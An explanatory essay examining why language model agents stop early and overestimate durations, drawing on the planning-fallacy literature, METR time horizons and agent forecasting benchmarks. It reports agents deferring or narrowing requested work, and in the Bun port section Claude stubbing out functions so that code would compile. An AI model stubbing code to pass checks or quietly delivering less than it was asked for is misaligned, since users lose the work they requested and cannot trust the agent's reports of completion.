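# Do language model agents inherit human norms about how much work fits in one sitting?

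## The question and the explanations that compete to answer it

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to read files and run programs, and choosing each step based on the results. Programmers now give agents jobs that would take a person days, and the agents often finish them in minutes or hours. Yet agents also stop partway through work they could apparently have continued, and they often describe what remains in the time units a human team would use. Researchers have not settled whether this habit of describing work in human terms explains why agents stop early.

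In the kind of case that users describe, a developer asks an agent to add a feature to a web application, and the agent splits the job into two phases. It finishes the first, a change to the database, in four minutes. Then it stops, says the second phase will take one to two weeks, and asks whether to proceed. The developer, who wanted the whole feature from the start, types "yes", and the agent finishes the second phase in a few minutes. Its estimate was too long by a factor of hundreds.

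A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, its instructions and any memory carried over between steps. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known examples. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of 222 tasks for testing how agents handle time, uses "agent" to mean the model inside its harness, which is sensible because either one can cause the agent to stop. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from receiving a task to handing back control. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at any moment in a session, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

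Deferral means handing back or postponing requested work that the agent could have continued, as in the case above. Scope narrowing means doing a smaller task than the one requested, such as converting twelve files out of forty, whether or not the agent's closing message mentions the other twenty-eight. An agent that stops because it lacks a password it needs has not deferred the work, since it could not continue.

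### Three claims inside one question

The idea that agents inherit human norms about how much work fits in one sitting contains three separate claims:

1. Agents price their own work at human rates.
2. Agents treat some amount of work as enough for one session.
3. These learned norms cause agents to stop.

Support for the claim about time estimates is easy to find. In *Quick Tip*, Stark (2026) reports that during about four months of building a product with Claude Code, he repeatedly asked for a plan, and the agent proposed a phase of six to eight hours of coding time, then finished it in about ten minutes. These estimates are too high by a factor of about 36 to 48. He theorizes that models learn how long software takes to build from books and other writing about human projects, and so estimate the time a human would need.

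Something similar happens in other harnesses. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a thread on the user forum of the software-building service Replit, one user told the agent that it was an AI developer and should give a more accurate figure. The agent replied "I was estimating for a human developer" and gave a new estimate in minutes. This reply is weaker evidence than it seems, because the user had just suggested that explanation and language models readily agree with people who correct them. The new estimate is more interesting, because it was still twice as long as the work took. On a much larger set of tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that forecasts were mostly too high. This is the reverse of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

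Evidence for the claim about sittings is weaker and harder to interpret. Stark complains that Claude suggests breaks and tells him to rest, as if the workday were ending. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported the same behavior and said that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. But advice to go to bed concerns the user's stamina. A model could learn the conventions of the working day, and consideration for other people's sleep, without applying any limit to its own work.

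The causal claim matters most in practice, and neither of the other claims implies it. An agent can produce a wildly wrong duration and then ignore it. Stark's agent did this when it estimated that a phase would take most of a working day and then completed it.

### How a wrong estimate could produce a stop

One argument for a causal link assumes that, at each natural break, the agent compares its estimate of the remaining effort with its remaining budget and continues only if the work fits. If so, an inflated estimate can make the agent stop too early, as well as distort its plan.

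Suppose ten minutes of real work remain and sixty minutes are available. The agent estimates the work as a person would, at 400 minutes. That is 40 times too long, an error within the range Stark reported. The agent therefore stops, although it had six times as long as it needed. On this account, agents finish the jobs they expect to take hours and hand back the ones they expect to take weeks, so users lose help with the large jobs, where a fast machine would have saved them the most time.

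The trouble lies with the budget. In the example the 60 minutes come from a clock and the 400 come from human experience. An agent that judged both on the human scale would count an hour of its own time as 40 hours of a person's, or 2,400 minutes. The 400 minutes would fit easily, and the error would cancel. To put it generally, let *r* be the real time that the remaining work needs and *b* the real time available. If the agent inflates effort by a factor *e* and the budget by a factor *s*, it continues when

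*e* × *r* ≤ *s* × *b*

which depends on the ratio *e*/*s* and not on *e* alone. With ten minutes of work and sixty available, a wrong stop requires the agent to inflate effort more than six times as much as it inflates the budget. The argument assumes a mismatch of that kind without giving a reason for it.

The argument depends on a budget against which the agent compares its time estimate. A user may set a deadline, which gives the agent a budget in real minutes, and an inflated estimate can then do the damage the argument describes. But many requests contain no deadline. The context window is a kind of budget, but it is measured in tokens, and it isn't obvious how a false belief about minutes would distort it. That leaves a learned sense of what fits in one sitting, such as an afternoon or a working day. A job estimated at 400 minutes fits in an eight-hour day and a job estimated at two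 weeks does not, however quickly the agent could do either. So without a deadline, the argument depends on the claim about sittings as well as the claim about time estimates.

More basically, agents may not make any such comparison. Project plans typically give a duration for each phase, so a model may write "one to two weeks" just because plans contain phrases like that, without the estimate affecting what it does next.

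If effort norms do cause stops, though, stopping should depend on how much effort a job would take a person, not on how long it takes the agent. Writing a short description for each of 500 functions would take a person a dull week, but an agent can do it quickly. A one-line fix that needs a three-hour test run is a small task for a person, who can do something else meanwhile, but a long session for an agent. Human norms should therefore make an agent more likely to stop when writing the descriptions, but not when making the fix.

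### Other reasons an agent might stop

Several other explanations also yield agents that stop early, and they can be told apart from effort norms, at least in principle.

The agent may stop because it is close to its context limit. Everything it reads and writes takes up room in its context window, and an agent with little room left has good reason to save its notes and hand over the work. Developers call it "context anxiety" when agents wrap up early as the window fills. If this is the cause, when the agent stops should depend on how many tokens it has used. The same agent on the same job should get further with a window twice the size, regardless of what a person would have charged for the work.

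Training may have rewarded short or cheap runs, since tokens cost money and users dislike waiting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two trade-offs between these savings and quality. In March 2026 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the interface seem frozen. It reversed the change in April after users complained that the product felt less intelligent. Also in April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, then withdrew the instruction four days later when one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two Claude models. The first change was to a setting and the second to an instruction, but the company also lists model training as a way to reduce verbosity.

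The account contains no evidence that training rewarded abandoned work, which is quite different from rewarding fewer words. If training for brevity is still the cause, agents should cut corners on all kinds of jobs, including those a person would finish in five minutes. Changing the effort setting should also change where agents stop, while correcting their time estimates should not.

The agent may instead stop because it wrongly believes the task is done. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed that one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tends to stop when it considers a task finished, though it may often be right. When an agent is wrong about this, its closing message should report success and list no remaining work, and a failing test should be enough to make it resume. This explanation fits the opening case poorly, because that agent named the phase it had not done.

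The simplest explanation is that the agent stops because it cannot do the rest. If so, it should make no useful progress when the user insists, and the part it leaves should be the hard part, which may not be the long one. Some general evidence suggests that ability is not usually the limit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without the jumps at new model releases that would be expected if capability alone drove it, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Users also changed what they asked for over those months, so we cannot tell from the trend why any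 particular turn ended.

Deference to the user is the hardest rival to separate from effort norms. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and had Claude classify why it stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
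| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

No row covers work that looked too large for one session. That absence means little, because a message such as "this will take two weeks, shall I proceed?" would probably be classified under approval. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Both deference and effort norms predict this increase, since complex tasks contain more decisions that belong to the user and also usually take people longer. The time estimate in the message is ambiguous too. It could be why the model stopped, or the model could include it because people who approve work like to know how big it is.

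Giving an agent permission in advance to continue should help distinguish deference from effort norms. A deferential agent should carry on once the user has said that it need not ask, while an agent with a norm about how much work fits in one sitting should still look for a place to stop. Stark came close to running this test. Before leaving on an errand, he told Claude Code not to stop or ask questions, and it worked for 39 minutes and merged eight branches of new code. But the same prompt told the agent to check the real time, define new blocks of work for itself and keep going until at least 11:10. Any of those instructions could have kept it working. The run is evidence against inability as an explanation, but it does little to help decide between deference and effort norms.

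### What a time horizon measures

The evaluation organisation METR publishes widely quoted "time horizons" for leading models, which measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Readers easily mistake a 50% horizon of five hours to mean that the model works for five hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading. METR uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

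This method uses human hours to measure how difficult a task is. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, since they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish the agents' run times because they vary too much with the provider and the setup. The hired professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, so someone who knew it would probably need less time.

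Confusing the hours a task takes a human with the hours an agent runs can create false evidence of early stopping. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours of human work, while Anthropic put the agent's running time per turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds at the median and 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. The sevenfold gap between five hours and 42 minutes doesn't show that Claude stops too soon, because the agent might finish a five-hour task in well under an hour, and most requests in Claude Code are presumably much smaller than that. Time horizons are more useful for judging inability, since an agent will probably fail at a task far beyond its horizon whether or not it stops early. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so even this check is imprecise for the newest models.

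### Machine throughput: the port of Bun

Throughput, the amount of work an agent completes per unit of clock time, is another separate quantity. One of the largest published examples is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute. He merged the result once Bun's existing tests passed on all six platforms. The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed, and the tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the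 port by hand.

His agents rarely had to judge how much work was enough, because he ran them in loops. In each pass, an agent did the next item on a list, two other copies of Claude looked for faults, and the corrections were applied. When the first full attempt to compile the new code produced about 16,000 errors, those errors became the list, so after fixing some, an agent had no occasion to suggest leaving the rest for later.

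An agent could still narrow the scope of its own item, and some did. Asked to get the code to compile, Claude began to "stub out" functions that contained errors, replacing them with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the practice stopped within a few hours. Human effort norms are hardly needed to explain it, because a stub does make code compile and is the easiest way to satisfy the literal request. Another placeholder, which reached the merged code, set the size of a block of memory to 64 where the original had 2,048, and real projects later ran into the lower limit. A comment said the proper value would come in "Phase B". Sumner had divided the port into lettered phases, so the agent may simply have been following his plan, even though the comment reads like a classic deferral.

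In calendar time, the port went about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for the engineers, which is close to the ratio in Stark's ten-minute phase. But 64 agents running day and night for 11 days come to almost 17,000 agent-hours, compared with roughly 6,000 working hours for three engineers in a year. The agent-hours figure is an upper limit, because 64 was the peak number of agents and a badly configured disk kept freezing the machine. In the usual group of four, only one agent wrote the code while the others reviewed it or applied corrections. Even so, much of the speed came from running many agents at once and through the night. The right conversion from human time therefore depends on the job, how many agents share it, and how much of their effort goes into checking, so an agent could not learn the factor of 40 in the stopping argument once and apply it to every job.

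## How people estimate and divide work, and what models have learned of it

Agents' forecasts of how long work will take are mostly too high, whereas people tend to underestimate, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Agents could still have learned their forecasts from people, because how long people say work will take differs from how long it takes them.

### The planning fallacy and its remedies

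The best-known demonstration, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), began with a telephone survey of 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student predicted when they would realistically submit, and when they would submit if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded the real dates. The 33 students who submitted before the records ended took 55.5 days on average.

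| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Most accurate guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

Four students had still not submitted two semesters after the survey, so the true average was longer. Even the students' worst-case dates were a week too early, though in a group this small that gap could be due to chance. Although the students underestimated how long they would take, those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

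Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They said a person can take an inside view of a task, by working out how they will do it, or an outside view, by asking how long similar tasks took. The inside view tends to leave out delays, because people don't plan to be delayed. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 74% of their thoughts were about how the task would go and only 7% were about their own past experience.

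Reminding people of the past isn't enough to correct their optimism. In one experiment, students had one or two weeks to do a computer assignment that needed about an hour. Those who received no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled how late they usually finished such work were almost as optimistic. The bias disappeared only in a group that also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their average was accurate because predictions that were too long balanced those that were too short, but individual predictions still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the group without instructions.

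Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, finds out how long they took, and bases the forecast on the distribution of those times. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends an informal version, which is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore whatever seems special about the new one.

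A forecast based on past projects depends on which projects are chosen for comparison. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a government organisation that forecast a software project from a similar one it had just completed. The earlier project had an exceptionally skilled team. The new team was more ordinary, and its project ran far over time and budget.

This problem is extreme for an agent, because people did the work in almost every past project it could have read about. If it followed the standard advice perfectly and looked up how long similar projects took, it would report a human duration. The method that corrects people's optimism would therefore make the agent's estimate far too long.

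Human writing about durations also has no single bias for a model to learn. Buehler and colleagues asked a separate group of students to predict when the people doing the computer assignment would finish. These observers overestimated, predicting 8.5 days on average, whereas the people doing the assignment had underestimated, predicting 5.5. But in an experiment with teams building Lego models, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recount, the builders underestimated their total working time and outside judges underestimated it even more for the larger teams, apparently because they overlooked the time four people need to coordinate.

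### Why projects overrun

Researchers disagree about why people stay optimistic. Buehler and colleagues found that students blamed their past delays on one-off causes, which would let them treat the next task as different. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* argues instead that people underpredict because expecting an easy task is pleasant, and that on average this pleasure outweighs the harm from planning badly. On this theory, paying people to predict accurately should reduce the bias and paying them to finish quickly should make it worse, and existing experimental results generally fit these predictions. A model that copied people's estimates would inherit their optimism even if neither explanation applied to the model itself.

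Optimism may also explain less of the error in people's time estimates than it seems to. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions across many fields and found overestimates about as often as underestimates, with a typical error of 20% to 30%. Small software tasks did not tend to overrun, but software projects of at least 100 working hours did, by a median of about 20%.

They give several reasons why overruns could be common even if forecasters had no bias. One is that a client who takes the lowest bid tends to pick a company that has underestimated the work. When 35 software companies bid for the same project, the 17 that knew more about it from a preliminary study asked for as much as 70% more on average than the other 18. Another is that errors are lopsided, since a task estimated at two hours can take six hours longer than predicted but not six hours less.

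Deception may also play a part, though this is hard to prove. A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects found no average overrun against the budgets set when construction started, but the roads cost 53% more than the earlier estimates parliament had used to decide whether to build. People who want a project approved have a reason to make the early estimate low, but honest forecasters also know less at that stage.

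### The size of the task and the wording of the question

The direction of the bias depends on the length of the task. According to Vierordt's law, from 1868, people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of one to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate long ones, both when remembering and when predicting how long they took.

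In projects that last months, part of the apparent tendency to underestimate larger tasks more may be a statistical artefact. Suppose ten workers do the same job, each with a forecast of 100 hours, and some have bad luck and take 130. If a researcher sorts the jobs by actual time, these count as "large", and every large job has overrun even though all the jobs were identical. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost reported greater underestimation of larger tasks, while those that measured size by the forecast found little or none. Controlled experiments avoid the artefact by fixing the size in advance, for instance as a number of sheets of paper to count, and they still find the effect. But they use small tasks, and what counts as "long" shifts with the other tasks people have just done.

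Written estimates also depend on how people are asked for them. The clearest evidence concerns anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software professionals estimated the same task, some after learning how many hours the customer expected it to take. Those who heard no expectation gave a median of 160 hours. The median was 300 hours when the customer expected 800, 100 when the customer expected 40, and 60 when the customer expected an absurd four, even though the researchers had told everyone to disregard the customer's figure.

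The unit people estimate in also affects the estimate. Professionals who estimated a small task in working days gave the equivalent of 88 hours, while those who estimated it in hours gave 45. The figures in project plans therefore reflect the customer's hopes and the template's unit as well as the work needed, so a model that learned from them would not have learned a clean measure of how fast people work.

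### How programmers divide work

People's beliefs about how much work fits into a period and their habits of dividing work imply different amounts to do at once.

People tend to overestimate how much they can do in a short period. Students surveyed by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen expected to read four pages in five minutes but only ten in 30 minutes. Information technology professionals thought they could finish about 20% of a project in 20 hours and 50% in 100 hours, which implies twice as much work per hour in the shorter period. Discussing these studies, the British Psychological Society warns that splitting a software project into rapid releases may encourage unrealistic estimates of what each release will contain. An agent that inherited this belief would take on too much in a session, which is the opposite of handing work back early.

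People tend to plan work in small portions. Many software teams use Scrum, which divides work into "sprints" of a month or less, often two weeks. Before a sprint, the team decides which items it can finish. It often sizes them in story points, which measure an item's effort relative to other items in the same project and have no fixed value in hours. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen outline one version of the method that starts by dividing the work into tasks that should each take at most about one person-week. Teams that base their plans on how much they completed in previous weeks seem to predict their next week fairly well.

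By that convention, a feature that would take a person two weeks is too large to be a single task. An agent that estimated the feature at two weeks could split it simply because people split work of that size in project plans, without having any sense of how long it can work itself.

Programmers also submit their code in small pieces. Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change modified 24 lines and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Small changes are easier to review, and this still matters when an agent writes the code and a person checks it. An agent that delivers a small change and waits for review may be helping the reviewer.

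The limits on a programmer's day apply less to agents. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* drew on 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. In a later summary of the work, Parnin said that a programmer is likely to get only one uninterrupted two-hour session a day. Programmers interrupted while editing a piece of code got back to work within a minute only 10% of the time. Meetings, tiredness and the effort of remembering where they left off give people reasons to stop at a tidy point. An agent has no meetings and does not get tired, although a full context window can similarly make it lose track of earlier work.

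When programmers put off work, they sometimes leave a comment, often beginning with the word TODO, admitting that the code is incomplete or needs fixing later. Researchers call this "self-admitted technical debt". *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Potdar and Shihab, 2014) examined four large open-source projects and found such comments in 2.4% to 31% of files, depending on the project. Programmers eventually removed only 26.3% to 63.5% of this debt. More experienced developers introduced most of it, and its amount did not rise with time pressure, so it looks more like ordinary practice than a response to emergencies.

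Public code therefore gives models many examples of people putting off work and never returning to it. But the reported frequencies are shares of files with at least one comment admitting to deferred work, and a file with a single TODO may be otherwise complete. They don't measure how often a programmer who was asked for a whole feature delivered half of it. Comments in finished code also don't show where their writers ended a session.

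### How one estimate can be both too low and too high

Suppose a programmer estimates that a feature will take five working days, or 40 hours, and it takes 60. An agent asked to build the same feature gives the same estimate and finishes in 40 minutes. The estimate was a third too low for the programmer and 60 times too high for the agent.

The agent's error combines the person's error with the difference in speed. If *E* is the estimate, *H* the time the person needs and *A* the time the agent needs, then

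*E*/*A* = (*E*/*H*) × (*H*/*A*)

In the example, *E*/*H* is 40/60, or about 0.67. The person needs 3,600 minutes and the agent 40, so *H*/*A* is 90. The product, *E*/*A*, is 60, so the agent's estimate is 60 times too high. The planning fallacy reduced the agent's error. If the programmer had correctly estimated 60 hours and the agent had repeated that figure, it would have been 90 times too high.

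People typically take about 20% longer than they estimate, which makes *E*/*H* about 0.83. This has little effect compared with a large difference in speed, so an agent's overestimates are not evidence that it failed to learn from optimistic people.

The equation also predicts where the error should change direction. If a small fix needs a three-hour test run, a person who forgets how slow the tests are might estimate two hours. An agent that repeated this estimate would be too low, because the tests take as long for an agent as for a person, so *H*/*A* is close to 1 and the only error left is human optimism. Agents that copy human estimates should therefore overestimate writing and editing, which they do much faster than people, and overestimate far less, or even underestimate, when the length of a task depends mostly on machine run time. An agent that padded every estimate to be safe would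 overestimate both kinds of work.

### How well models estimate human effort

All this assumes that models can estimate reasonably well how long work takes people. Several groups have tested whether they can, mostly to save developers from estimating it themselves.

Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, 2026) gave four language models the titles and descriptions of items from 16 software projects and asked for story points. Without examples, the models' estimates had average correlations of 0.24 to 0.38 with the points developers assigned. Specialised models trained on 80% of the data reached 0.32 to 0.33. When the researchers compared only the ranking of items, all four language models did better than the specialised ones.

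The models had more trouble with each project's scale, which is unsurprising because one team may give a five to work that another would give a thirteen. Five examples covering the project's range raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the four models by this measure, from 0.38 to 0.45. These correlations are modest, but some of the models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers limited answers to around 20 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing.

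One result suggests that the models don't estimate effort the way people do. Developers generally find it easier to say which of two items needs more effort than to put a number on each. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to compare pairs, it chose correctly 63% of the time. When they instead ranked the same kinds of items by the numbers DeepSeek had given each one separately, the order was right 74% of the time. The other three models showed the same pattern.

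Story points are developers' estimates, so this experiment measured how well models reproduce those judgements rather than how well they predict the time the work took. This is no great drawback for the question of inherited norms, since the judgements are what a model would have inherited.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a second agent in *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026). This agent reads the record of a finished Devin session and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for the same result. For comparison, Cognition asked 126 users how long their own sessions would have taken them without Devin. Their answers covered 258 sessions, of which Cognition used 25 to develop the system and 233 to test it.

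The estimator's figures had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' figures on a log scale, which counts a doubling equally for short and long tasks. About half of its estimates fell within a factor of two. The number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation, compared with 54% for the full estimator. A two-line fix can follow hours of investigation, which appear in the session record but not in the line count.

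Before correction, the model's estimates were consistently too low. Cognition fitted the formula

*h* = 2.28 × *m*^0.923

where *m* is the model's estimate in hours and *h* the corrected one. An answer of one hour becomes about 2.3 hours, and an answer of eight hours becomes about 15.5. Multiplying everything by 2.08 worked almost as well.

These estimates don't establish that models overestimate people's speed by a factor of two. Cognition told the estimator to be conservative, assuming an engineer who already had the right expertise and leaving out any part of the problem that the user had solved in the request. Both instructions lower the estimate. The users' figures are uncertain too, because nobody did the tasks by hand. People imagining their own work might guess too low, as the thesis students did, or too high if they were pleased with Devin and knew that its maker was asking.

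Cognition also compares its result with two others. METR's estimator reached a correlation of 0.83 on 34 Claude Code sessions, but the transcripts came from only seven of METR's technical staff. Anthropic had Claude estimate the duration of 1,000 tasks from open-source projects using only their titles and descriptions. Claude reached a correlation of 0.46, while human developers reached 0.67 on the same tasks. Models thus seem to estimate better when they can see how the work went, and somewhat worse than people when they have only a short description, which is closer to the situation of an agent making a plan.

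A high correlation does not show that the scale is right, since a model that multiplied every true duration by 60 would still correlate perfectly. The factor of about two in Cognition's correction is better evidence about scale, and it is much smaller than the errors agents make about their own work. Stark's agent estimated six to eight hours for a phase that took it ten minutes. Even if it had overestimated the human effort by a factor of three, a person would still have needed at least two hours, 12 times as long as the agent took. Most of the error would then come from the difference in speed. An agent that says "two weeks" may therefore be giving a fair estimate of how long the work would take a person.

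## Experiments on how long agents say their work will take

When an agent estimates "two weeks", it may mean how long a person would take, so a clearer test is to ask how long the agent itself will take. Researchers have put this question to about a dozen models. Most of the forecasts were too long, but by much less than the estimates in the plans that developers complain about.

### Tasks that take seconds

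In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested four models on 68 short tasks, from printing "hello world" to writing a regular expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns. Before each task, the model answered "How long will it take you to complete this?" Garikaparthi then timed the task from sending the request to receiving the full response. The times ranged from one to 90 seconds.

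GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran on local hardware. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too long.

| Model | Median estimate ÷ actual time | Mean estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on 11 counter-intuitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 | 6 |
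| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | not significant | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | not significant | 5 |

The paper's headline result, that models overestimate durations by four to seven times, holds only for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The small open models typically guessed too short, and their mean ratios of estimated to real duration are above 1 only because a few guesses were far too long. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.79 times the real duration on easy tasks but 0.39 times on the hardest ones.

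The prompt may have pushed the estimates up, since models may anchor on example numbers as people do. It gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples of how to format the answer, but the OpenAI models took roughly 20 seconds at most on tasks of medium difficulty or below.

Varying how much GPT-5 reasoned gives better evidence, because the examples in the prompt stayed the same. Its median estimate was about eight to nine times too long at the two lowest effort settings and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra time spent reasoning, which brought the actual durations closer to the estimates. GPT-5's estimates seem not to have accounted for the time its reasoning would take.

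The paper draws the same conclusion from Qwen3-8B's optional thinking mode, which produces three to five times as much text, but these results support it less well. If the model's estimates had stayed the same, the median ratio should have fallen by a similar factor. It fell only from 0.78 to 0.59, so Qwen3-8B apparently raised its estimates in thinking mode, though by less than the increase in text.

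A model that cannot estimate how long a task takes might still identify the longer of two tasks. On randomly chosen pairs, the models were almost always right. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 pairs that were harder to rank, including 11 counter-intuitive ones in which the task that looked harder finished sooner. For example, writing the regular expression engine took 12.6 seconds, while answering a history question took 13.1.

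GPT-5 answered only two of the 11 counter-intuitive pairs correctly, which suggests that it judged by how hard each task looked. A model that ranked tasks by human effort would make the same mistake. But the test is too small to establish that GPT-5 judged this way. A model guessing at random would score two or lower about 3% of the time, and if all four models in the test guessed at random, the chance of at least one scoring that low would be about 12%.

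Three of the 11 pairs also differed by less than 5%, which meets the paper's own definition of a near-identical pair. In one of these three, the harder-looking task took slightly longer on average and counted as the faster one only because it was faster in most of six trials.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that required running commands and editing files, such as building a web page and reorganising old code. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds, but its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times as long as the actual times. They ranged from about four minutes for a data analysis to 25 minutes for a set of tests. GPT-5 forecast about ten minutes for building a command-line tool and eight for reorganising the old code, though most people would probably need longer.

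GPT-4o's forecasts had no consistent bias. It overestimated the time needed for the two jobs that it ended within 12 seconds. It ran for just over ten minutes on the other four, probably until it reached a time limit, and it had underestimated three of them.

The models were also poor at estimating how long they had taken after they finished. Without a clock, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took about eight seconds, and 30 seconds for some runs that took ten minutes. A model that cannot tell how long its work took cannot use its own experience to correct an estimate derived from people.

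### Telling bias from insensitivity

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use measures that distinguish an agent that overestimates every task by the same factor from one that gives much the same answer whatever the task is. If an agent forecasts *F* minutes for a task that takes *T*, it misses by a factor of *F*/*T* or *T*/*F*, whichever is larger. The deviation is the geometric mean of these factors over all tasks. A deviation of 1 means that every forecast was exact, and a deviation of 3 means that forecasts are typically too long or too short by a factor of three.

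The slope comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and run times:

log *F* = *α* + *β* log *T* + *ε*

Here *β* is the slope, *α* is a constant and *ε* is the remaining error. If *β* is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and if *β* is 0, the forecast does not depend on the task's length.

Two invented agents show why both measures are necessary. Each forecasts three tasks that will take it 4, 20 and 100 minutes.

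| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 4-minute task | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Forecast for the 20-minute task | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Forecast for the 100-minute task | 300 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Deviation | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Average bias (geometric mean of *F*/*T*) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 |

The deviations are almost the same, but the agents have different problems. Dividing agent A's forecasts by three would make them perfect. Agent B's forecasts are right on average but unrelated to how long any particular task takes, so rescaling them wouldn't help.

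The agents would also behave differently if they handed back every job they expected to take more than two hours. Agent A would hand back the 100-minute task, which it could have finished in time. Agent B would never hand anything back, because it expects every job to take 20 minutes. Long forecasts can therefore make an agent stop early only if it overestimates the large jobs in particular.

### Forecasts for longer work

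The main forecasting study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko covers much longer work than Garikaparthi's. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include science questions, office work on a computer, software engineering and reproducing published research. The researchers tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

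For each task, the agent read the description in one session and estimated how many minutes the task would take. In a separate session it did the task with no time limit and no requested duration, while a timer ran outside its working environment. Separate sessions matter because an agent that has just given an estimate might adjust its work to match the estimate.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median run time | Deviation | Average bias | Slope |
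|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |

All three agents have slopes close to 1, so their forecasts grow roughly in proportion to the work, which makes them more like agent A than agent B. Sol overestimates by a factor of about three on average. Fable and Astra have little average bias because forecasts that are too low offset many that are too high, but a typical forecast is still wrong by a factor of nearly three. Some of this error is unavoidable, since each agent did each task only once and the same task can take longer on one run than on another.

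All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, even though Fable's median run was twice as long as Sol's. Sol's larger error therefore seems to come from finishing sooner than the others and not allowing for it, much as GPT-5 did not allow for its effort setting. We would expect equal medians if the agents judged the task and ignored their own speed, but the medians don't prove this, because the agents may have given different forecasts for the same task.

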